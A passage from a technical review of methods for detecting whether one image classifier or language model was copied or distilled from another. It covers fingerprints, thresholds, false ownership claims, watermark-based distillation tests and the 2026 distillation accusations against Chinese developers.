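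The second step is easiest when the weights of the owner's model are available. Without them, ModelDiff changes the images at random and keeps the changes that help. This gave correct results for 70–80% of pairs after 20,000 to 60,000 changes, which took one to three hours. Further changes made the results worse because the images began to affect unrelated models too.

### ModelDiff's benchmark and its twelve failures

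To test the method, Li and colleagues built a collection of 114 image classifiers. Two were public models trained on ImageNet, 84 were students made from these two directly or in several steps, and 28 were trained separately. The collection contains 144 pairs in which one model reuses the other. For each pair, they made 71 reference pairs by replacing one model with an unrelated one. They counted a result as correct if the real pair had a higher similarity than all 71 reference pairs.

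The table compares ModelDiff with a simpler fingerprint, which checks whether two models give the same labels to the same adversarial images:

| How one model reused the other | Pairs | ModelDiff correct | Label matching correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting it to a new task | 12 | 100% | Not applicable |
| Pruning (removing weights) | 36 | 100% | 89% |
| Quantisation | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation into the same architecture | 12 | 100% | 75% |
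| Stealing into a different architecture | 12 | 0% | 0% |
| Adapting to a new task, then compressing | 60 | 100% | Not applicable |

ModelDiff was correct for 132 of the 144 pairs, or 91.7%. Label matching cannot handle half of the pairs, because they involve a change of task. On the other 72, ModelDiff was correct for 83% and label matching for 74%, so much of ModelDiff's advantage comes from applying to more pairs.

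All 12 failures were stolen models with a different architecture from the original, which is the case where an owner most needs a method that doesn't depend on architecture. Li and colleagues explain that stealing a model this way is almost the same as training a new one, because the original only supplies the labels for the training data. The stolen models were also less accurate, which suggests they had learned less from the original.

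The change of architecture may not be the main cause. In the distillation experiment, the students kept the original's architecture and also learned from its internal activations, whereas the stolen models had a new architecture and learned only from outputs. The benchmark contains no student with the original's architecture that learned only from outputs, so it can't separate the effects of these two differences.

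The benchmark also leaves out the common case in which two companies separately adapt the same public model. Its reference models are unrelated to the original, for example because they come from a different public model. The two companies' models will both inherit much of the public model's decision boundary, so a high ModelDiff score would correctly indicate a shared origin even though neither company copied the other.

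### Fingerprints near the decision boundary

If the suspect has the same classes as the original, comparing labels is enough, provided the probe inputs are well chosen. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) uses images near the original's decision boundary but not on it. Even the smallest modification of a copy could change its label for an image exactly on the boundary, while almost any model for the task would probably give the same label to an image far from it, whether or not it was copied.

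The search picks two classes, i and j, and looks for an image that minimises

ReLU(Z_i − Z_j + k) + ReLU(Z_other − Z_i),

where each Z is the model's score for a class before it converts the scores into probabilities, and Z_other is the highest score among the remaining classes. The sum reaches zero when class j leads class i by at least k and no other class scores higher than i. With k = 1 and scores of 2.0 for i, 2.5 for j and 1.2 for the best other class, the sum is 0.5, so the search goes on until j's lead has grown to 1. A larger k makes the answer more stable when a copier modifies the model, but also makes unrelated models more likely to give the same answer.

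Cao and colleagues used 100 such images per model and measured how often a suspect model gave the same label as the original. For a classifier of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), 15 modified copies matched on 71–100% of the images. None of 80 independent models matched on more than 9%, even though 50 of them had the same architecture and training data as the original. For an ImageNet classifier, the copies matched on 90–100% of the images, and ten independent models matched on at most 1%.

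Such a wide gap makes the threshold easy to set, but these copies were easy to recognise. Cao and colleagues made them by fine-tuning, partly retraining or pruning the original, so every copy started from the original's weights. They didn't test student models that had learned only from the original's answers.

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, designed a fingerprint for such students. It relies on the fact that a student learns the original's mistakes along with its correct answers, while an independent model learns from the correct labels. The owner trains 18 students on labels from the original and 18 reference models on the correct labels. The owner then searches for slightly altered images to which the original and its students give the same wrong answer but the reference models don't. Lukas and colleagues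 call these images conferrable and score them by

(share of students with the wrong answer) × (1 − share of reference models with it).

Only images that score at least 0.95 are kept. There are 18 models on each side, and all the models on a side must agree for an image to pass, because one student that differs from the rest lowers the score to 17/18 ≈ 0.94.

A fingerprint's ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model, so guessing gives 0.5. For retrained students, IPGuard reached 0.63 and the conferrable images reached 1.0. The conferrable images also worked on copies with other convolutional architectures, although all 36 of the owner's own models had the original's architecture. This is much better evidence about copying across architectures than the IPGuard experiments.

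An AUC of 1.0 means that some threshold separates these particular models perfectly. An owner would still have to choose a threshold for other models, and the best value here ranged from 63% to 87% depending on how strongly the search could alter the images. Training 36 additional models is also impractical if the original was expensive to train. Lukas and colleagues found two ways of training a student that removed the fingerprint. They also assume that a thief has few correct labels of their own.

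One could also skip this careful selection, create images that fool the owner's model, and use the number that also fool the suspect as a similarity score. In Severi and colleagues' experiments, such images tended to fool networks at a small Zest distance more often, which supports the idea. But many adversarial inputs also fool unrelated models. If 60 of 100 images fool the suspect and between 50 and 65 fool each independent model, the result is not evidence of copying. The score also depends on how easy the suspect is to fool in general, so a student as hard to fool as VGG-11 was in those experiments could look unrelated to its teacher.

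### Using the original's mistakes

*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) shows that much simpler probe inputs work about as well. The method takes ordinary images that the owner's model misclassifies and checks whether the suspect makes the same mistakes. It requires no gradients or additional models to create the images. The paper calls this the Anna Karenina heuristic, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

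A short calculation shows when mistakes make better probe inputs than random images. Let d be the disagreement between the two models, and let e_O and e_S be the error rates of the owner's model and the suspect. Where the owner's model is right, the two can differ only if the suspect is wrong, which accounts for at most e_S of all inputs. The remaining disagreement must fall on the owner's mistakes, so the models differ on at least

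(d − e_S)/e_O

of these. With d = 12%, e_O = 10% and e_S = 5%, a random image has a 12% chance of revealing that the models differ. An image that the owner's model gets wrong has a chance of at least 70%.

The guarantee no longer holds if the suspect makes more errors. In the earlier two-class example, models A and B were wrong on 10% and 15% of the inputs and disagreed on 12%, which makes the formula negative. Godinot and colleagues suggest a majority vote over several queries to make the test more reliable, but here B repeats 65% of A's mistakes, so more queries would make a false accusation more likely. A threshold based on independent models avoids this because it accounts for how many mistakes such models normally share.

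Godinot and colleagues compared all the methods at a 5% false-alarm rate, with 100 queries each. SAC, one of the methods in the table, also uses misclassified images, but it measures how similar a model's outputs for different images are to one another, then compares those similarities across models.

| Method | Pruned copies detected | Students trained on probabilities | Students trained on labels |
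|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 71% | 46% | 7% |
| IPGuard | 94% | 64% | 12% |
| ModelDiff | 94% | 59% | 14% |
| Zest | 86% | 74% | 38% |
| SAC | 92% | 81% | 59% |
| The original's mistakes | 91% | 78% | 46% |

Students that saw only labels are hard to recognise, as the last column shows. Testing on random images detected 7% of them, barely more than the 5% of independent models it wrongly flagged. ModelDiff and IPGuard did little better, and even SAC missed about two in five. The comparison puts Zest at a disadvantage because it normally uses far more queries. When the thief instead queried the original with adversarial images, SAC detected all the students and testing on the original's mistakes detected 92%, while no other method exceeded 29%.

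Every method, including random images, detected all the unmodified and fine-tuned copies. Godinot and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks are too easy to show which methods are better. A high overall score, such as ModelDiff's 91.7%, may mostly reflect how many easy copies the benchmark contains.

### Setting the threshold

Li and colleagues flag a suspect if it is more similar to the owner's model than every reference model is. If an innocent suspect is just like 71 reference models, each of the 72 is equally likely to have the highest similarity score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1/72, or about 1.4%. With k reference models, the chance is 1/(k + 1). Li and colleagues recommend using "several" reference models. Five would give a false-alarm chance of 1/6, or 17%, and 99 would be needed to reduce it to 1%.

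This calculation assumes that the models are exchangeable, meaning that every ranking of their scores is equally likely if the suspect is not a copy. Reference models that are pruned or fine-tuned versions of one another have similar scores, so 71 models from five training runs may guard against a false accusation little better than five models would. The suspect may also resemble the original more than the reference models do for reasons other than copying, such as similar training data, the same public starting model or similar accuracy. The reference models should therefore match the suspect as closely as possible in everything except the alleged copying.

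The instructions for *Zest-Model-Distance* use a much looser rule, which counts two models as related if their distance is below the average for independent pairs. Suppose five independent pairs have distances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The average is 1.0, so the rule would wrongly flag two of the five. If the distances are spread symmetrically around the average, it will flag about half of all independent pairs. A threshold that only 1% of independent pairs fall below would be much safer, but estimating it takes more than the five pairs the instructions recommend as a minimum.

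A threshold can also take known copies into account. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for setting it: the highest score among independent models, the lowest score among known copies, and the average score of both groups. For conferrable images on CIFAR-10, these rules put the threshold at 28%, 87% and 57.5% of matching answers. A suspect that matches on 60% would count as a copy under the first and third rules and as independent under the second. The first rule catches more copies, but the second is less likely to implicate innocent developers. An evaluator should decide which error is worse, and choose a rule accordingly, before seeing the suspect's score.

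Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, show what happens when methods don't operate at the same false-alarm rate. They tested five black-box methods on 8 students extracted by querying and on 144 comparisons between independent models:

| Method | Extracted students flagged | Independent comparisons flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff | 50% | 4.0% |
| MetaV | 87.5% | 4.8% |
| Zest | 25% | 7.6% |
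| IPGuard | 50% | 30.6% |
| SAC | 100% | 39.6% |

MetaV trains a classifier to recognise copies from their outputs. SAC looks best in the first column, but it also flagged two in five independent models as copies. IPGuard's false-alarm rate of 30.6% is much higher than in the experiments of Cao and colleagues, where independent models almost never matched the original. The experiments used different datasets, independent models and thresholds, so a false-alarm rate from one may not hold in another.

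Some newer methods change how a test combines the results from its probe inputs. *IrisFP* (2026) divides the probe inputs into groups, each with its own threshold, and calculates the share of groups in which the suspect reaches the threshold. *LiteGuard* (2026) trains a small verifier for each probe input to turn the suspect's output into a confidence between 0 and 1, then averages these values. Both methods still need a final cut-off, and its false-alarm rate depends on which independent models the owner tests.

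### Why a positive result may still be wrong

Even a test with a low false-alarm rate can flag more independent models than copies if few of the suspects are copies. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, 10 of which are copies, with a detection rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average, the test will flag 9.2 of the 10 copies and 9.9 of the 990 independent models, so about 48% of the flagged models will be copies.

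The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × detection rate / false-alarm rate.

Here the odds before the test are 10 to 990, and a positive result multiplies them by 92. The same result is far more convincing if there was already good reason to suspect copying. If access records suggest a 50% chance that a particular competitor copied the model, a positive result raises that probability to 99%.

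The table shows how much the result depends on the error rates when 10 of 1,000 suspects are copies. The last row uses ModelDiff's results for students trained on labels, from experiments by Godinot and colleagues.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a flagged model is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 92% | 1% | 48% |
| 92% | 5% | 16% |
| 14% | 5% | 3% |

Searching a whole marketplace for copies therefore requires a very low false-alarm rate, which takes many tests to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an owner would have to test 299 independent models without a false alarm. Zero false alarms in 144 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The 144 comparisons by Shao and colleagues provide less evidence than that, because they reuse the same 48 models.

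A second test helps only if it makes different errors from the first. If two tests each have a false-alarm rate of 1% and their errors are unrelated, both will flag an independent model in one case out of 10,000. But if both rely on adversarial images near the same boundary and one wrongly flags an unusual independent model, the other may well do so too.

### False claims of ownership

A dishonest owner can choose probe inputs that make innocent models look like copies. Liu and colleagues studied this risk for 16 ownership tests, all of which check whether a suspect model gives certain answers to certain inputs. Only copies are supposed to give those answers, but the owner can pick adversarial inputs that fool most models for the task, then present the shared mistakes as proof of copying.

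If the owner has to deposit the fingerprint with a third party before the suspect model exists, nobody can tailor the evidence to that model. The dated deposit also helps to establish who copied whom, which a similarity score such as ModelDiff's can't show. But it doesn't prevent false accusations. Inputs that fool most models will probably fool future ones too, so a dishonest accuser can register them in advance.

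Liu and colleagues tried making false accusations under six tests, four of which use watermarks. On CIFAR-10, they prepared false evidence for the test with conferrable images and tried it on an independent model with a different architecture and different training data. The model gave the "stolen" answer to 94.3% of the inputs, more than any of the three thresholds requires. They also succeeded against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition, which matched on 68.4% of the inputs, above the strictest threshold for this test, 36%. An accuser whose own classifier had 75% accuracy could still claim one with 86.3% accuracy under the middle threshold.

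Liu and colleagues argue that IPGuard has the same weakness, but they did not test this. The attack worked against every test they tried under the middle threshold, and against all but one watermark under the strictest. A match between registered inputs and a suspect's answers therefore isn't convincing unless someone other than the accuser has checked the inputs.

Shao and colleagues found that unusually easy images can make independent models look like copies, even to methods that compare outputs more broadly. In tests with photographs of dogs, using such images reduced the average ModelDiff distance between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. Shao and colleagues treat Zest as equally vulnerable, but its average distance between independent models fell from 0.177 to 0.114, which is still above the average of 0.095 for real copies.

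A neutral judge can catch both tricks by running the accuser's probe inputs on independent models that the accuser has never seen. If the test flags these models too, its result is not evidence of copying. For fingerprints, the judge can also generate the probe inputs, and only needs to when a dispute arises. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser who can query the judge's models many times may learn to get around the check, so the judge should limit the number of claims.

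Developers can also train their models to resist adversarial inputs. In one experiment, this reduced the match with false evidence from 94.3% to 32.5% but also lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. A 32.5% match would still exceed 28%, the most lenient threshold for conferrable images.

#### Fingerprints with a chosen target

Shao and colleagues propose a fingerprint that leaves an accuser less freedom. The owner first registers a pattern of 256 bits, such as a logo of 16 × 16 black and white squares, then alters the probe images until the model's responses reproduce the pattern. In one version, each bit shows whether the response to an altered image stays close enough to the response to the original. In another, each bit is the sign of a weight in a LIME-style linear fit. A suspect model counts as a copy if the bits from its responses differ from the pattern in at most 80 of the 256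 places.

This threshold was calculated by assuming that an independent model produces each bit like a fair coin toss. Such a model would get about 128 bits wrong, and the chance of 80 or fewer errors would be below one in a billion. In the experiments, independent models got about half of the bits wrong on average, and no copy got more than 22.7% wrong. The method recognised all 48 copies, including the eight extracted students, and flagged none of the independent models.

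The one-in-a-billion figure depends on the bits being unrelated to one another, which an average error of one half doesn't establish. Suppose the 256 bits formed 16 groups of 16, and the bits in each group were always all right or all wrong. An independent model would then pass if it got at most 5 groups wrong, and the probability of that is about 10.5%. Real bits are unlikely to be so closely linked, but neighbouring parts of an image often affect a model in similar ways. The experiments support only the weaker claim that the false-alarm rate is a few per cent or less.

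The owner also fits the probe images to several modified versions of the original, so that later copies will reproduce the pattern too. A copy made in a way that these versions don't represent would be a harder test.

### What a negative result means

A copier who expects a test can try to defeat it by changing the model or by processing its inputs and outputs. Godinot and colleagues list resistance to such evasion as an open problem. Most published detection rates come from copies whose makers did not try to evade detection, so the rates would probably be lower for copiers who did.

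A low score can therefore be very weak evidence that a model wasn't copied. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a suspect is a student trained on the original's labels, and ModelDiff doesn't flag it. With a detection rate of 14% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, ModelDiff fails to flag 86% of such students and 95% of independent models. The probability that the suspect is a copy therefore falls only from 50% to 47.5%.

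## Testing whether one language model was built from another

A developer can start from another language model's weights and then fine-tune them, prune them or merge them with a third model's. The developer can also distil the other model, called the teacher, by training a student model on the teacher's text. The student may have any architecture, and its weights may start from random numbers or from a model unrelated to the teacher.

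A fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's hidden units in their original order, along with many of the parent's unusual mistakes and slight memorization of the parent's training texts. A student model distilled from a teacher but given its own starting weights has a different arrangement of units, so independence tests on weights correctly find no evidence of inherited weights. The student also learns only from the teacher's responses to the developer's prompts. If those prompts were all about mathematics, the student is unlikely to share the teacher's mistakes about law.

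A model can inherit its weights from one model and be distilled from another. DeepSeek made one of its small reasoning models by training Llama 3.1 8B on text generated by its own much larger R1. A test for inherited weights should correctly point to Llama, and a test for distillation should correctly point to R1.

### Agreement on the next token

*Model Provenance Testing* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposes a test for inherited weights. The test counts how often the source model and the suspect continue a prompt with the same token, and compares this with the agreement that independently trained control models reach. For example, if the source and the suspect agree on 620 of 1,000 prompts while the controls reach 480 to 530, the 90 agreements above the highest control are the evidence that the two models are related.

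The test needs only one token of output per prompt, but its result depends on how the prompt is formatted. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, may follow "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A chat service wraps the same words in a template that marks them as a user's message, and its reply may begin with "The" or "That". Their first tokens then differ even if one model is a fine-tuned version of the other.

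### Stemma: inherited answers to exam questions

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, reduce this problem by asking multiple-choice questions, so that every model chooses from the same list of answers. They call the set of prompts to which a model gives the same answer an "induced decision region", by analogy with the regions of a classifier. Their test measures how many of the source's decisions the suspect has kept:

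1. Put 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, to the source model. Rotate the four options so that each appears once under every letter.
2. Keep the questions that the source answers wrongly, provided it chooses the same option consistently and by a clear margin.
3. Remove questions on which an unrelated model tends to choose the same wrong option.
4. Rank the rest by these criteria and keep the best 40.
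5. Ask the suspect these 40 questions in all four rotations. The score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source's choice.

Stemma uses wrong answers, much like the test on a classifier's own mistakes that Godinot and colleagues studied. Unlike fingerprinting methods that use inputs near the decision boundary, Stemma avoids inputs where the model almost gave a different answer, because a little fine-tuning could change which one it gives.

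In one example with Qwen 2.5 7B as the source, its instruction-trained version matched the source's choices on 32 of 40 random questions, and the unrelated Qwen3 1.7B matched them on 21. On 40 selected questions, the two models matched the source on 39 and 10, respectively.

The tester needs the source's scores for each option but only text from the suspect. Zhang and colleagues compared each of 14 source models with 55 other models, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. The table shows each test's ROC AUC (guessing gives 0.5) and the share of related pairs it detects when it wrongly flags 1% of the unrelated ones.

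| Conditions | Next-token agreement: AUC / detected | Stemma: AUC / detected |
|---|---|---|
| Each model in its recommended prompt format | 0.556 / 19% | 0.967 / 88% |
| Varied system prompts and sampling settings | 0.570 / 23% | 0.995 / 94% |
| No chat templates for any model | 0.988 / at most 82% | 0.965 / 90% |

Next-token agreement works well when the tester controls the format, and it ranks pairs slightly better than Stemma does. But it performs close to chance under the conditions an outsider normally faces.

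Stemma's higher score in the second row doesn't show that changing the settings makes detection easier, because the two rows include different kinds of related pairs. The second row covers only a developer's base model, its instruction-trained version and that version under different settings, while the first also includes fine-tuned and merged models. The 1% false-alarm rate is also imprecise, since it corresponds to only about seven of the 672 unrelated pairs, and these pairs reuse the same 56 models.

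The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters. A much stronger model makes fewer mistakes on MMLU, and some of those may be correct answers that the answer key marks wrong, which other strong models would also give. The questions are also public, so someone who copied a model could train the copy to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues did not test such evasion, and they advise against basing an accusation on a score alone.

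### The order of the training data

Both tests compare behaviour, but models can also behave similarly because they share training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, look for evidence that shared data can't explain. Language models memorise recent training texts slightly better than earlier ones. If a suspect model assigns higher probabilities to texts that came late in the owner's training run, it probably descends from that run. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so the probabilities from an independent model shouldn't follow the owner's training order, even if it was trained on the same texts.

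The test has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of passages from the owner's training data and note when each one occurred.
2. Calculate the suspect's log-likelihood for every passage.
3. Subtract the log-likelihood under an independent reference model, because some passages are easier to predict than others. This step is optional, but it reduces the number of queries about tenfold.
4. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the results and the training order.

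The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For an independent model, the standard error is about 1/√n for n passages. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore one standard error from zero with 10,000 passages and ten standard errors from zero with a million. The p-value is valid for any data, provided the owner shuffled them, so the test can control its false-alarm rate without suitable independent models for comparison.

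Kuditipudi and colleagues tested about 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training order is public. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small Pythia models that fine-tuning had damaged badly. Their loss on text like their original training data was 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for their parent models. For one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

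The test also exposed an error in a model's documentation. EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, describes one 2.8-billion-parameter version as trained on data without duplicates, but that version's probabilities follow the order of the data with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

The main obstacle is access to the ordered training data, which most companies keep secret. An owner can run the test privately, but others then have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles. Access to the suspect model's probabilities is less of a problem, because the tester can estimate them roughly from text the model generates.

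In principle, a student trained only on text from the owner's model isn't independent of the training run either. But all the derivatives in these experiments had inherited weights, and the trace is much fainter in text. Kuditipudi and colleagues generated text with Pythia 6.9B and counted the phrases it shared with each part of the training data. The median p-value was 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens and 0.00026 with 19.2 million. A student's text would be one step further removed from the training order.

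A more sensitive version repeats the end of the owner's training run with the data in a different order, then checks whether the suspect model's text is more likely under the original model than under the retrained ones. In tests on very small models, a few hundred tokens were enough. The advantage disappeared when the suspect's developer had fine-tuned it on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

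### What open weights add

If the suspect's weights are public, a tester can also examine its internal activations. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, take each layer's average activations on harmful requests and subtract its average activations on harmless ones. They average the resulting directions over the middle layers to get a "refusal vector", and compare two models by the cosine similarity of their refusal vectors.

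| Change to the original model | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.97–0.99 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 0.80–0.96 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merging with another model | 0.67–0.79 |
| Removing the model's refusals | About 0.5 |

Independently trained models had similarities close to zero. In another test, the method assigned all 76 derivatives to the correct family. This was easier than it sounds because most of the families have layers of different widths, which rules out many wrong answers without any fingerprint.

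The fingerprint depends at least as much on how a model's hidden units are arranged as on the model's behaviour, although Xu and Sheng call it behavioural. Two random directions in a layer with 4,096 units typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016. Two models that refuse exactly the same requests could therefore have a similarity near zero if separate training runs had arranged their units differently. A student with its own starting weights would probably look unrelated to its teacher for the same reason. The cosine is also undefined for models with layers of different widths.

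The paper's one example of distillation doesn't contradict this. DeepSeek's distilled 8B model had similarities of 0.53 to 0.63 to four derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B. Xu and Sheng attribute these moderate values to distillation, but the model started from Llama's weights, so the values show its descent from Llama and give no information about its teacher, R1.

### Detecting distillation without a watermark

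Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, study models that take both images and text. Their distillation test, DistillTrace, relies on a teacher model assigning unusually high likelihood to its student's answers. Suppose a suspected student describes a photograph as "a red tram crossing a narrow bridge". If the teacher's log-likelihood for this answer is −12 and those of several reference models lie between −18 and −22, the answer is more typical of the teacher than of the reference models.

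Reference models are essential because every competent model will give some answers a high probability, such as "yes" when the question is whether there is a tram. Huang and colleagues name easy tasks like this and overlapping training data as causes of false positives. Comparing the teacher with reference models removes the part of its confidence that any similar model would share, and a statistical test then checks whether the rest is larger than chance would explain. As with classifiers, the result depends on well-matched reference models.

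Huang and colleagues report evidence of distillation for three techniques that don't copy parameters. The test doesn't need a watermark, but it needs probabilities from the teacher and the reference models. It also needs prompts about the subject the student learned from the teacher, because the teacher's influence may hardly show on other subjects.

AttnPrint, a separate fingerprint for inherited weights, measures how strongly words attend to parts of the image in each layer. Fingerprints designed for text can make two separately developed multimodal models look like copies, because many such models contain the same public language model. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B, for example, both use Qwen2. AttnPrint calculates one number per layer and pairs the layers by linear assignment, so it can compare networks of different depths.

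### Detecting distillation with a watermark

Watermarking gives the teacher's owner a stronger test, because the owner controls the trace that the student may inherit. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) considers watermarks that choose each token with a secret key instead of at random. Suppose a model would follow "answer" with "is" 60% of the time and with "equals" 40% of the time. A particular key might make the model always pick "equals" after "answer". Averaged over all possible keys, "equals" still appears 40% of the time, so readers don't notice the watermark. But text generated with that one key contains "answer equals" too often, and a student trained on it may learn to repeat the pattern.

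An earlier detector, by Sander and colleagues (2024), counts how often the suspect chooses the tokens that the key favours. It works poorly if each choice depends on several preceding tokens, because any given sequence of tokens rarely recurs. It also works poorly at low temperatures, where the teacher nearly always picks its most likely token and the key has little effect.

Chang and colleagues found that training on watermarked text also moves a student's weights in a slight but consistent direction that depends on the key. They can't see the suspect's weights, so they look for this direction in the effect of its text on another model:

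1. Choose a subject, such as mathematics. Have the teacher answer a set of prompts with the real key, and again with each of many decoy keys that its public service never used.
2. Collect the suspect's answers to other prompts on the same subject.
3. For each collection of answers, calculate the average change in a small probe model's weights that would make those answers more likely.
4. Remove the 100 directions in which these changes vary most among unrelated models, since they reflect the subject and the answer format.
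5. Calculate the cosine similarity between the suspect's remaining direction and the direction for each key, and rank the keys.

With M decoys, the p-value is (1 + the number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key)/(M + 1). If the real key scores higher than all of 999 decoys, the p-value is 0.001. Decoy keys remove the need for comparable reference models, because the same random procedure produces the decoys and the real key. If the suspect has never learned from the watermarked text, each key is equally likely to score highest.

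Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models on mathematical reasoning written by a 14-billion-parameter teacher model. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of the students when the watermark used a window of one token and 45% when it used three. The earlier detector found 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Because the students spanned 24 architectures and ranged from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters, these results are strong evidence that a test for distillation can work across architectures.

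The trace remained detectable after quantisation, pruning and further reinforcement learning. Continued training on text without a watermark can weaken the trace in the suspect model's answers, even if it remains in the weights. A negative result also applies only to the chosen subject.

This test works only if the owner watermarked the text before the student model learned from it. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026, so the test can't settle disputes about earlier Claude models.

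### Telling a student from its teacher

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, asks how well a student can pass for its teacher. A judge sees answers and has to identify the teacher's. The judge's advantage is the distance between its accuracy and the 50% that guessing would give:

advantage = |probability of a correct guess − ½|.

A student is indistinguishable within a limit ε if no judge from a specified class, with limited queries and computation, has an advantage above ε. The result depends on the prompts and judges, and a better judge could find differences that weaker ones missed.

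Hasan trained a Qwen and a Llama student on answers from a larger model of the same family, then compared each student with its teacher on prompts from a set of 5,000. Training raised the semantic similarity between student and teacher by 0.074 for Qwen, to 0.862, and by 0.060 for Llama, to 0.874. When a Llama model judged pairs of Qwen answers, its advantage over chance fell from 0.158 to 0.081, or from about 66% accuracy to 58%. Hasan counted only judgements that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. The remaining differences were clearest in style and format, in technical subjects, and in prompts with altered wording.

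This measures how well distillation worked, not whether it took place. The Qwen student's answers already had a similarity of 0.788 to the teacher's before distillation. An investigator who sees only the finished student, whose similarity is 0.862, can't tell how much of that similarity came from the teacher.

The methods differ in what the tester must have:

| Method | Relation it tests for | Access to the suspect | Watermark? | Independent models? |
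|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement | Inherited weights | One token per prompt | No | Yes, as controls |
| Stemma | Inherited weights | Text | No | Yes, to choose questions and set a threshold |
| Training order | Inherited weights | Token probabilities, or estimates of them | No | Optional |
| Refusal vectors | Inherited weights | Internal activations | No | Yes, to set a threshold |
| DistillTrace | Distillation | Answers to chosen prompts | No | Yes, with their probabilities |
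| Watermark basins | Distillation | Text | Yes | Yes, to remove what all models share |
| Bounded indistinguishability | None; it measures remaining differences | Text | No | No |

### The accusations of 2026

The best-known accusations concern distillation, but the published evidence comes from account records rather than any of these tests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

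| Developer | Exchanges | How Anthropic linked them to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to particular researchers; accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

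Anthropic also used network addresses and, in some cases, information from other companies. It did not report comparing Claude with the accused developers' models.

Account records can show who sent the requests and when, which a similarity score can't. If accurate, they also establish which company used the other's model. But the statement doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

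The records also don't show directly what the developers did with the answers. Training was a likely purpose of some prompts, such as those asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others had Claude grade answers so that its grades could guide another model's training. A student that receives only grades isn't trained on the teacher's wording, so DistillTrace or a watermark test might well find nothing. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists cleaning training data as another such use. A comparison of models could therefore miss some of what Anthropic objects to.

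The amount of text matters too. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and argues that even a share of this would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used for one stage of R1's training. But Anthropic attributed less than 1% of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which is about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens if they were of average length. CNAS's argument is much stronger for MiniMax, which accounts for most of the exchanges.

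In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three developers that Anthropic had named, and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models as teachers. For instance, they state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

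The signs the agencies describe also come from accounts and traffic. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and up to millions of requests on a single topic. It doesn't describe any comparison of models. SecureWorld also notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence for its claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

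The dates in the advisory conflict with the models' release dates. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after the first versions of R1 and V3 came out. The claim could be true of later updates to R1 and V3, but then the stated period is wrong.

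The accused developers have said little publicly about the evidence. None of the three had responded to Anthropic's February statement when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported on it. In July, after a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

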